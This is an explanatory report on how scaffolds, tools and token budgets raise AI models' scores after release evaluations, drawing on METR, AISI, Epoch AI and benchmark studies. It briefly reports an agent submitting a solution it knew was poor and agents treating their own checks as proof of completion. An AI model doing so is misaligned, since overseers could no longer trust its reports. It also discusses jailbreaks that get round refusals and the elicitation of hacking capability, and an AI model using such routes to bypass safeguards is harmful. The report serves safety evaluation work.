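# How scaffolds and tools raise an AI model's capabilities after its release evaluation

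## What a release evaluation measures and what can change afterwards

Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench Pro when it ran inside a standardised program called the SEAL scaffold. It solved 55.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding with its models, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

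Such differences matter because AI companies rely on test scores when they decide whether to release a model. Before a release, a developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. It compares the results with a capability threshold, the level at which it has said it will require stronger safeguards. It may also leave a safety margin and act before the model reaches the threshold. The developer runs these tests, which make up the release evaluation, on a particular date, with particular software around the model and a fixed budget. Afterwards other people get access to the model and write better software for it, and its scores can rise even though its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, have not changed.

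### The loop around a model

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or run a program, and it remembers nothing between calls except what someone puts back into its input. A scaffold is software that adds these abilities. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes it as a program that lets a model repeatedly decide to take an action or a step of reasoning. Many engineers call the same software a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms and defines an agent as a model plus its harness. A tool is a function outside the model that the scaffold lets it call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a laboratory program.

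Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The scaffold assembles an input from general instructions, the task, a list of tools with the format for calling each, and a record of the run so far. The model responds with text, perhaps a request to run the program's tests. The scaffold checks whether that text is a tool call, a final answer or malformed. It runs the tests itself, trims the output if it is long, adds it to the record and calls the model again. The model's input now includes the error message, and the model proposes an edit. The cycle continues until the model submits an answer or the run hits a limit.

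That limit is often a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one task (a token is a word or a piece of one). The record grows with every step, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long task the scaffold has to shorten or summarise the record, and the model can no longer see what was dropped.

Zhang and colleagues describe the loop in the notation of control theory. The full state of the run at step *k* is *x*ₖ. The scaffold shows the model a selection from it, *c*(*x*ₖ), and the model draws an action *a*ₖ from a probability distribution π(· | *c*(*x*ₖ)) that its weights determine. The scaffold then combines *x*ₖ, *a*ₖ and the observed result *o*ₖ into the next state, *x*ₖ₊₁. They conclude that error recovery and coherence over long tasks are properties of the scaffold and do not improve when the model does. That seems too strong, because a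 model that reads an error message in its record can change course without a special recovery mechanism, and a better model will do so more often.

Small scaffolds also do well. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, a command line. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, another software-engineering benchmark, are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times its size, though the figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates. Most of the extra code in the larger programs handles safety checks, user interfaces and extensions.

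### A score as a function of four things

*S*(*w*, *s*, *t*, *b*) is the share of a set of tasks that a model with weights *w* solves, averaged over repeated runs, when it works in scaffold *s* with tools *t* and token budget *b*. Zhang and colleagues write a score as *B*(*M*, *H*), where the harness *H* is everything outside the model *M*. We split *H* into three because scaffolds, tools and budgets require different resources, and different people control them. A release evaluation measures *S* for one combination of these four variables, or a few.

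An early METR experiment, on models that are now long out of date, measured how scores change with the weights and with the scaffold. The testers assembled 195 tasks and gave every agent 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what they thought an efficient solution needed. They first changed the weights and kept the scaffold fixed. That scaffold was a simple program whose only tools ran shell commands and Python. The raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, solved 30%. The testers then kept the June weights and added tools for browsing, file editing and vision, and finally a second model that rated eight candidate actions at every step. The score reached 38%, but the difference from 30% was not statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than the simple one on the same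 weights.

METR read this as tentative evidence that large gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, since it had tried only a limited set of techniques. METR also spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, which probably exaggerates how much OpenAI's further training contributed.

An evaluation's score can also depend on its token budget. The success rates of METR's agents had stopped rising by 500,000 tokens, so more tokens alone would not have helped them. If the success rate is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is only a lower bound, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out.

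The effects of the four inputs also don't simply add up. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. The baseline scaffold also had a different set of tools from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools (*t*) rather than the scaffold (*s*).

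*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three harnesses and warns that a scaffold that helps one model can hurt another, and that a difference between two scaffolds means little until someone has checked how much the score varies between runs of the same scaffold. The paper also cites a public leaderboard on which one model scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, while the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

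### Why a score rises when the weights stay the same

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists typical techniques: prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, adding an agent scaffold, and having copies of the model criticise one another. These are all post-training enhancements, meaning anything that raises performance after the main training run. The term also covers light fine-tuning, a short round of further training, but that changes the weights *w* and so falls outside the question of what fixed weights can do.

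A later score can be higher because the original evaluator left known techniques unused. Sometimes the cause is a bug or another avoidable failure. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) describes a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. It calls such failures "spurious" and tells evaluators to fix them or count the run as a success. More elicitation effort can raise scores substantially. Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified under low elicitation and 62.2% under high. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) rates it extremely likely that evaluations at the time overlooked important threats or elicited too little of the models' capabilities.

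New techniques may also appear after the release, and even the most careful evaluation on the release date would have missed them. They kept appearing over the years surveyed in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, and the research group therefore expected the capabilities of models already in use to keep improving.

Someone may also build a scaffold for one kind of task. METR describes fixes that work in one setting but may do harm in others, such as special logic for a website that the browsing tool misreads. A person who cares about one website will write that logic for it, which a general evaluator will not do for every website.

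*XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the performance of XBOW's agent doubled once it used GPT-5. OpenAI had described the model's cyber capabilities as comparable to those of its predecessors. XBOW sells automated penetration testing, which means breaking into clients' systems to find weak points, so it was reporting on its own product. The doubling measures the effect of putting a new model in XBOW's specialised scaffold, not the gain from moving GPT-5 out of OpenAI's test set-up into XBOW's. It suggests that a general test can miss a difference between models that appears in a specialised scaffold.

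Two quantities keep these cases apart. Let *K*₀ be every combination of scaffold, tools and budget that somebody could have put together on the release date with the techniques then available. Let *K*₁ be the larger collection that people will be able to put together by the time the model goes out of use. If the evaluator tested the combination (*s*₀, *t*₀, *b*₀), then:

- elicitation gap = the highest *S*(*w*, *s*, *t*, *b*) within *K*₀, minus *S*(*w*, *s*₀, *t*₀, *b*₀)
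- headroom = the highest *S*(*w*, *s*, *t*, *b*) within *K*₁, minus *S*(*w*, *s*₀, *t*₀, *b*₀)

Both collections need a spending limit, because nobody can pay for unlimited tokens. The size of the gap therefore depends on whose budget one assumes.

Suppose a model is tested on 100 hacking exercises. At its release in January, the developer's evaluators see it solve 40. A stronger team using only techniques public that month would have got it to solve 55. Eighteen months later, people using methods that nobody had in January get the same weights to solve 70, and no one does better before the model is retired. The elicitation gap was 15 exercises (55 minus 40), and the headroom was 30 (70 minus 40).

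If the developer works harder in January and reaches 52, the gap shrinks to 3 and the headroom to 18. The headroom still includes the 15 exercises that depend on later methods, however hard the evaluators work. In January the developer knows only its own score. It can estimate the 55 by hiring a better team, but it can only forecast the 70.

An average can also hide a specialised gain. Suppose five of those last 15 exercises came from one group's scaffold, built solely for the ten exercises about database servers, where it raised the successes from four to nine. The overall score rose by only five points, but the success rate that matters to an attacker targeting a database server rose from 40% to 90%.

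### Who can add gains

The people who can raise *S* after release control different inputs to it. Most of them use a model through an API, which lets customers send text to a model on the developer's computers and pay for the tokens. A downstream developer is anyone who builds on a model that another organisation trained, such as a customer who builds a product or an agent through an API. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

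| Who | Weights | Scaffold, tools and budget | What the original developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can retrain or fine-tune | Full control, including updates to its own products | Undo its own changes |
| API customers | At most fine-tuning through the API, where the developer offers it | Any scaffold and tools they can build; budget up to what they pay for and the API allows | Monitor, refuse requests, cut off access |
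| Users of open weights | Full control | Full control, within the computing power they have | Cannot recall the copies |
| Thieves of weights | Full control | Full control, within the computing power they have | Cannot recall the copies, and may not know of them |

An API customer who never fine-tunes can still work with three of the four inputs. Fine-tuning through an API allows less than having the weights does. OpenAI's fine-tuning API allowed only one kind of training in 2024, and METR thought that full access might bring substantially stronger results. Evaluators can often use models and tools that outsiders lack, but they lose most of this advantage over an attacker who has open or leaked weights.

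A great many outsiders also build scaffolds and tools. Barbaste and colleagues counted more than two dozen actively maintained coding harnesses in July 2026 besides the eleven they studied. In all the cases that Epoch AI reviewed, adapting a model to an enhancement cost less than 10% of its original training, and often less than 0.1%, although some enhancements made each use up to about 100 times more expensive. Redwood Research argues in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* that a developer probably cannot devise a test that stands in for the entire machine-learning research community. Still, few outsiders could reach the top of *K*₁. AISI notes that malicious actors vary in technical ability, subject knowledge and computing power, so a score that an expert laboratory reaches may overstate what a lone criminal can do with the same weights.

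### Capability, permission and willingness

A model may fail at a task because it is unable to do it, because its surroundings do not allow it, or because it declines. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of capability based on affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities a system has. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain from its current position. In the paper's example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but the sum is reachable if it can browse the web and find a calculator there.

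In these terms *S* measures contextual capability, which a better scaffold or a new tool increases, while the absolute capabilities, which the weights determine, stay the same. Internet access is both a tool and a permission. If an evaluator switches it off, the resulting score is weak evidence of what the model can do in a product that later switches it on. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends asking whether the task needs each affordance, then using permissions to limit what that affordance allows.

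Willingness concerns what a system tends to do, which Sharkey and colleagues call its propensities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition that separates ability from willingness, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero on that exercise whether or not it could have written one. METR therefore classes ethical refusals as spurious failures, which a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove. When a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal, later raises the score, it does so by making the model more willing to do the task, without increasing its ability.

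The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances when they identify risks, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. But a developer can enforce permissions only on the copies it runs. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can decide whether the model may use the internet.

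## How the gain from scaffolds and tools is measured

The gain from a scaffold or tool is the difference between two scores for the same model weights. Researchers run the model with scaffold *s*₀, tools *t*₀ and token budget *b*₀, run it again with at least one of these changed, and compare the two values of *S*. They express the gain in percentage points, as a ratio of time horizons, or as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain that looks small in one unit can look very large in another.

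### Percentage points and time horizons

Most studies subtract the model's success rate without the scaffold or tool from its success rate with it. The result depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Suppose a model solves every task a skilled person could finish within an hour and fails all longer ones, and a new scaffold raises that limit to two hours. If 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks take a skilled person between one and two hours, the score rises by 10 points. If 40 do, it rises by 40 points, and if none do, the scaffold appears useless.

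The significance of a gain also depends on the starting success rate. A rise from 5% to 10% doubles the successes but barely reduces the failures, while a rise from 90% to 95% halves the failures.

Percentage points also leave out token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several harnesses on the same models and found that their pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points. The confidence intervals included zero for all but the largest of these differences. Tokens per solved task, however, differed by a factor of up to 40. For anyone on a fixed budget, saving that many tokens is a large gain, because they can be used for more attempts.

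A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In the example above, the horizon doubles from one hour to two, and the ratio is 2 on any benchmark with enough tasks of about the right length to locate the horizon. METR (2026) points out that a horizon is the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and that models usually finish much faster than people do. This means a scaffold that doubles the horizon does not make the agent work unattended for twice as long.

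Horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which is wide enough to include double the central estimate (324 minutes). Two scaffolds tested on the same tasks share part of this uncertainty, so comparing them directly can detect smaller differences. METR (2026) still found no significant difference between two specialised coding scaffolds and its own general ones. Both measurements also have to come from the same version of the test. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing infrastructure, its estimates for many models changed, mostly within the earlier margins of error.

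### Compute-equivalent gain

Neither unit lets anyone compare a better score in mathematics with a better score at predicting the next word of a text, which researchers measure on a different scale altogether. Epoch AI proposed a common currency in its December 2023 survey of post-training enhancements. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, and more of it tends to raise performance across the board. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute would have raised the score as much as the enhancement did. The definition has four steps:

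1. Train a model with compute *C*, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance *p* without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C* and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need in order to reach *p\**.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

The third step is the hard one because nobody trains a whole series of models to find the exact point where the bare score reaches *p\**. The survey therefore often gives only a lower bound. If a bare model trained with compute *D* scores worse than the enhanced model, and performance rises with compute, then *C′* must be larger than *D* and the gain must be larger than *D*/*C*.

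Schick and colleagues, for example, built Toolformer by fine-tuning a language model with roughly 6.7 billion parameters to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Training the original model had taken about 1.5 × 10²² operations. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps on batches of 128 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, which comes to about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 0.1% of the original training. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, used no tools and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. So *C′* exceeds that figure, and the gain exceeds 3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²², or a little over 20.

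On a set of question-answering tests, the comparison was with a smaller bare model, OPT, which had about seven times Toolformer's training compute, and the gain is more than 7. In translation, Toolformer did not improve significantly even though it could call a translator, so the gain is 1. The gain from one technique thus ranges from 1 to more than 20, depending on the test.

The true gain could be below 20. The definition assumes efficient training, but GPT-3 was trained on only 300 billion tokens, far fewer for its size than later scaling research recommended. A more efficiently trained model without tools might have matched GPT-3 with less compute. The calculation also leaves out the compute that went into the tools, one of which was a separate question-answering system.

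### What the 2023 survey found

Epoch AI sorted enhancements into five classes and worked out the gain and the computing required for examples of each. It measured the one-time computing for fine-tuning as a share of the computing used in the original training, and compared the computing per use with that of the bare model.

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
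|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | WebGPT: GPT-3 fine-tuned to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: examples in the prompt show the model how to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS: an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
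| Choosing among solutions | A second, fine-tuned model rates 100 candidate answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Only the prompting and scaffolding rows involve no fine-tuning, so they are the most direct evidence of what a model can do with unchanged weights.

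The survey ran no experiments of its own. It took results from papers that had introduced the techniques, and warned that confounding factors made exact estimates difficult. It expressed little confidence in any single figure but considered the figures informative in aggregate. Some are very fragile. The estimated gain of about 400 for LATS on a second test, where a model answers questions by combining several facts, comes from a line drawn through two data points. People who introduce a technique also have reason to test it where it works best. The gain from chain of thought came out smaller when the survey recalculated it with newer models and different data.

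A technique can match a large increase in training compute on one test and still be less useful overall, because extra training compute tends to improve a model at almost everything, while a tool such as a calculator improves it at arithmetic. An evaluator who treats a gain of 20 on one test as equivalent to 20 times the training compute will overestimate the model almost everywhere and may still underestimate it in the one domain the tool was built for.

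In some of the most worrying cases, the gain can't be given as a figure. The survey describes an agent by Boiko and colleagues that combined several copies of GPT-4 with laboratory equipment, searched the web for a procedure and wrote the code for a liquid-handling robot. A bare language model cannot run a chemical experiment however much compute went into its training, so there is no *C′* at which it would match the agent.

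The gain also changes with the size of the model. Chain of thought usually helped larger models more, so a figure measured on a small model may be too low for its larger successors. Each gain in the table was calculated at the scale used in the original paper. The estimates don't cover how gains grow with training compute or how large the total gain is when several enhancements are combined, so multiplying the numbers in the table would be a mistake.

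### METR's experiment of 2024

METR measured gains directly in the experiment described in the previous section. GPT-4's score rose from 5% to 30% through OpenAI's further training, and then to 38% through METR's scaffold work. What can be concluded from these numbers depends on details of the set-up.

The tasks came from 12 families. They included programming puzzles, repairs to misconfigured servers, two beginner-level hacking exercises and one small machine-learning experiment. Question answering and reasoning made up about three-fifths of the total weight. None of the agents' developers had worked with these tasks, and METR believed the tasks were not in the models' training data.

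METR's own work also included switching to OpenAI's message format for calling tools. A copy of GPT-4 trained on 8,947 human ratings rated the eight candidate actions at each step. The score was 30% before this work and 38% after it, each with a margin of error of 6 points either way. If the two errors were independent, the difference would be 8 points, give or take about 8.5, which is consistent with both no gain and a gain of 16 points.

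METR also measured gains against the improvement from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 inside its best scaffold. OpenAI's further training produced about the same gain as that replacement, and METR's own work produced about a third as much.

These gains may be too high. METR chose tasks that it expected to be suitably difficult for current agents. For some task families, it first ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent and kept the family only if the agent solved something. This concentrates the tasks in the range where the agents differ most, as in the hypothetical benchmark with 40 tasks between one and two hours. The brief prompting of the raw model also inflates OpenAI's part of the gain.

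There are also reasons to think the measurement understates the gains from elicitation. The tasks were not especially dangerous, and OpenAI had presumably optimised GPT-4 for ordinary work, so easy improvements may have remained in areas such as hacking or biology. METR did not have full access to the weights, and it skipped several obvious techniques, including training the agent on human demonstrations. It also developed most of its methods for GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo. If GPT-3.5 Turbo could have done better with equal attention, the gap between the two models was smaller than it looked, and the gains from elicitation were larger relative to that gap.

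The experiment remains useful because one team tested changes to the weights and the scaffold separately, on tasks it had not used for development. Few results in the 2023 survey allow such a clean comparison.

### Why the baseline decides the size of the gain

The same agent can have several gains, depending on the baseline, and a company selling it could truthfully quote any of them. METR's best agent, for example, scored 33 points above the raw GPT-4, 8 points above the simple agent on the June weights, and more than 8 points above the two public scaffolds that did worse than the simple agent.

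The LATS result has the same problem. GPT-3.5 in the LATS agent outscored GPT-4 on the programming test, but GPT-4 had a basic prompt with a few solved examples and could not test its code. Adding LATS would produce a smaller gain if the model could already run and correct its programs. Chain-of-thought prompting would likewise add little to a recent model that reasons step by step without a special prompt.

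*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a model's score can vary with elicitation effort. For the low-elicitation scores, 17 models ran in one simple scaffold with a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor. Each run stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, and when the record became too long, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages other than the instructions. In this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, as mentioned in the previous section. The high-elicitation score of 62.2% was the best public result with that model.

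The difference is 29 points. With the better scaffold, the model solved nearly twice as many tasks, and failures fell by more than two-fifths. But several things changed at once. The strongest public scaffolds typically gave the model more tools or more computing per task, and often had knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and trying again. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and if the two scores came from different versions, part of the gap comes from the weights rather than the scaffold.

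Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that almost every high-elicitation score comes from a different scaffold. Those scores do follow the public frontier, though, while scores from a uniform scaffold do not. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the team found a much smaller gap between low and high elicitation, which they thought was probably because people had put far less effort into that benchmark. A small gap on a benchmark that few people have worked on is therefore weak evidence that little is left to gain. This matters because hacking is one of the capabilities that release evaluations are supposed to catch.

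Weak baselines can also come from old models or outdated methods. Starace cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers that evaluated language models. The median paper tested models 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks. A gain measured over such a baseline may shrink or vanish on a current model. The format of the test can also distort the comparison. Starace cites a large experiment on safety benchmarks in which Gringras found that scaffolds had little effect when the question format stayed the same.

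For a release decision, the relevant baseline is the set-up the developer tested. A published gain over a weak scaffold may be a fair estimate of what the developer's evaluators missed if they also used a weak scaffold, but it is little guide to how much more capable the model could become if they already used a strong one.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Until recently each team handled such choices in its own way. AISI found that methods of elicitation were often inconsistent and carried over poorly from one model or task to another. Its Science of Evaluations team therefore wrote a checklist for all of the institute's research groups. An experiment that follows it goes roughly like this:

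1. Establish an appropriate baseline, so that everyone knows what the new technique has to beat.
2. Decide what type of analysis the experiment needs, for example a comparison of two scaffolds on the same tasks.
3. Run a pilot study. A few cheap runs reveal bugs and give an idea of how much the scores vary.
4. Keep the tasks used for development apart from the tasks used for the final score, so that no answers leak from one to the other, and check whether the two sets differ in kind.
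5. Find and fix egregious failures.
6. Make sure that the model uses its external tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that could help, including step-by-step reasoning, until they are exhausted.
7. Report the results in a common format, including the techniques that did nothing.

Reporting failed elicitation attempts keeps colleagues from repeating them. It also keeps readers from seeing only the successes and concluding that elicitation nearly always works.

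AISI described elicitation as partly a craft and treats the more intuitive elements of the checklist as evolving norms. It motivated the work with the claim that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, the same range as in the 2023 survey. That survey contains no experiments and its gains are specific to single domains, so the range is a reason to look for gains but a poor estimate of how much any particular model will gain.

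NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more detailed instructions. NAAIMES is a network of the European Union and nine countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. It recommends splitting the tasks three ways. Evaluators look at two to five items by hand to see how the model behaves, use about 70–80% of the items to tune prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score, without looking at them during tuning. They should also record every setting they tried, what they discarded and why they chose the final one. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and what matters is that each set has enough items. NAAIMES formally leaves agents out of the guidance's scope but considers many of the practices applicable to them.

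### Why the final tasks must be new

NAAIMES counts tuning on the same tasks used for the reported score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. For example, suppose a team writes 20 scaffolds that each have a 40% chance of solving any given task. On 100 tasks, chance alone moves a score by about 5 points up or down, so the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 49%. The team picks that scaffold and reports a gain of 9 points, although it is no better than the others. If the team runs it on 100 new tasks, the score will on average fall back to 40%.

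Tuning can also produce a real improvement that holds only for the tasks used in tuning. For example, a scaffold may contain the right file name for one exercise or a hint that happens to fit five others. METR recommends comparing the agent's scores on the development tasks and the test tasks. If the development score is much higher, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets, the elicitation has probably adapted to particular tasks. METR then suggests running a less heavily tuned version of the agent to see whether the tuning lowered the test score.

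Some gains from specialisation are real, though. Someone who wants to break into one type of server would still use a scaffold that works on nothing else. To measure that threat, the new tasks should contain different servers of the same type. Unrelated tasks would miss a gain that an attacker could use, while memorised details would count as skill if the test reused the same servers.

Tasks held out for the final test can't be used for development. If METR had divided its 195 tasks as NAAIMES suggests, with a quarter for the final score, it would have had 49 tasks for the final test. With a success rate near 40%, the margin of error would have been about 14 points either way. METR instead developed its agents on other tasks and kept all 195 for the test.

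Even a large experiment can miss a moderate gain if results vary widely between runs. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested repeated revisions of a scaffold on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games. It defined the gap as the change on development tasks minus the change on held-out tasks, so a positive gap means part of the apparent improvement did not carry over to the held-out tasks. The study followed 27 independent lineages, each a chain of revisions from a starting scaffold *H*₀ to a final one *H*₂. The change from *H*₀ to *H*₂ had a standard deviation of 11.92 points across lineages.

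That spread determines the smallest gain the study could reliably detect. The standard error of the average change is 11.92/√27, or 2.29 points. A real change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.4 points, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. By the same formula, detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 124 lineages. Running each scaffold more often helps only a little if most of the variation lies between lineages. Under one plausible assumption, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable gain only from 6.4 to 5.9 points, and ten evaluations of every scaffold version would add about $145,000 to the cost.

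So "no significant gain" can mean that a scaffold has no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect its effect. METR's 8-point result could mean either.

### Why a plateau is not a ceiling

Elicitation usually yields smaller gains as a team runs out of ideas, but this plateau doesn't show that the model has reached its limit. A team can only report the best score among the set-ups it tried. That score cannot be higher than the best one in *K*₀, the collection of everything that somebody could have built at the time, and it may be much lower. If Pimpale and colleagues had spent another week on prompts for their simple scaffold and gained nothing, they would have seen a plateau near 33%, while another team already had a score of 62.2%.

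The plateau METR saw at 500,000 tokens likewise applies only to the agents it ran. An agent that uses extra tokens to check its work or make several independent attempts might keep improving.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should fix every spurious failure on the development tasks. They may then stop once they have dealt with all major causes of failure, or with the five most important if new kinds keep appearing. The remaining failures count as "real", which means only that they have no obvious fix. Some come from the model's limits, while others could be fixed by a scaffold that nobody has built yet because it would take a lot of work, and evaluators usually cannot tell which is which.

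Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should also declare that they don't think another team could significantly improve on their score. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. Someone should later compare the evaluators' projections with what people got out of the model. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation that followed them.

An independent attempt is the best check on a plateau, especially if the second team has different expertise and does not start from the first team's scaffold. If several such teams reach similar scores, the elicitation gap is probably small. Their agreement is much weaker evidence about headroom, because they are all limited to the techniques available at the time. LATS, for instance, combined ideas from several earlier agents and beat them on the same kinds of task.

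## How the design of the agent loop changes scores

*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides a scaffold's work into building the text the model sees, carrying out the action the model chooses and deciding when to stop. Agent loops arrange these jobs differently, which changes when an error can be detected. Most of the thirteen open-source coding agents in a taxonomy by Rombaut, cited by Barbaste and colleagues, combine several basic loops.

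A small task shows how three basic loops differ. Suppose an agent must find out how many more people lived in Lisbon than in Porto in 2011 and give the answer in thousands.

### Act, observe, repeat

ReAct is the basic loop of action and result, with no separate planning or checking. On the population question, the model searches for Lisbon, reads the result, searches for Porto, subtracts and submits. Nothing checks an action before it takes effect, so the model can only correct an error after the result reveals it. For example, if a search returns an error message, the model reads it and tries another query.

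Models are good at repairing failures that occur during a task. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, compared runs in which the same model attempted the same command-line task in two scaffolds. They examined 192 points at which something had visibly failed. In 180 of them, the model responded without a prompt from the scaffold. The most common response, diagnosing or patching the fault, cleared the failure in 116 of 133 cases.

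An error that produces no message is harder to repair. If the Lisbon figure covers the whole metropolitan area and the Porto figure only the city, both look like ordinary numbers and the agent goes on to give a wrong answer. Li and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures came at the end of a run, when an agent took its own check as proof that the task was done.

Simple loops also work badly when actions can't be undone. Claude Code can start extra copies of the model for searching or planning, but its main agent runs a simple loop. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on a task that allowed only a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs, the model used most of the queries on an automated script that never printed the results. The mistake became apparent only at the next step, after those queries were gone.

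### A planner, an actor and a rater

Another design splits the work among several roles, each with its own prompt. In Starace's version, the planner writes a short list of next steps and is not allowed to use tools. The actor uses tools to carry out the steps and submits an answer. The rater then checks whether the answer addresses the question in the right format, and either accepts it or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the planner revises the list and the actor tries again.

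The rater adds a check just before the run ends, where ReAct has none. It could spot that the two population figures cover different kinds of area, or that the answer is in people instead of thousands. But if the same model plays every role, the rater has the same knowledge gaps as the actor and may accept the same mistake. It may also reject a correct answer and cause unnecessary work.

METR's Triframe scaffold checks each action before taking it. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. Triframe can therefore prevent an error, whereas Starace's rater can only send back a finished answer. In the task with limited queries, a check like this might have rejected the script before it ran. However, Triframe needs several model calls for every action, and the comparison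 doesn't help if all the proposals share a flaw.

### A written plan, then execution

In a plan-then-execute loop, the model first writes a complete plan without tools. The scaffold then puts the plan in a fresh prompt, and the model carries it out with tools. This guards against omissions. For example, Starace's planner has to restate the required format, so the executor's prompt includes requirements such as "in thousands" from the start.

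The weakness is that the planner writes the plan before seeing any search results, and the executor cannot send it back for revision. If the plan relies on a census page that does not exist, the executor has to improvise.

A plan can also lead a model to stick with a poor solution. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, again in Claude Code, made a four-step plan and did not recognise until the fourth step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway. METR wondered whether the model strongly tends to tick items off a list and is averse to unticking them. Claude Code prompts its models to keep to-do lists on long tasks but doesn't forbid changes to them, so the model could have revised its plan.

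### What the GAIA experiment measured

Starace tested these three loops on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions, and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The plan was for five models to attempt 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times with each loop, for a total of 6,255 runs. Of these, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

The table gives the percentage of Level 2 questions that each model solved. Runs that ended in a technical error count as failures, except that the last column leaves out runs spoiled by one software fault.

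| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Gap | Gap without the faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

At Level 1 the gap for GPT-5.5 was only 4 points.

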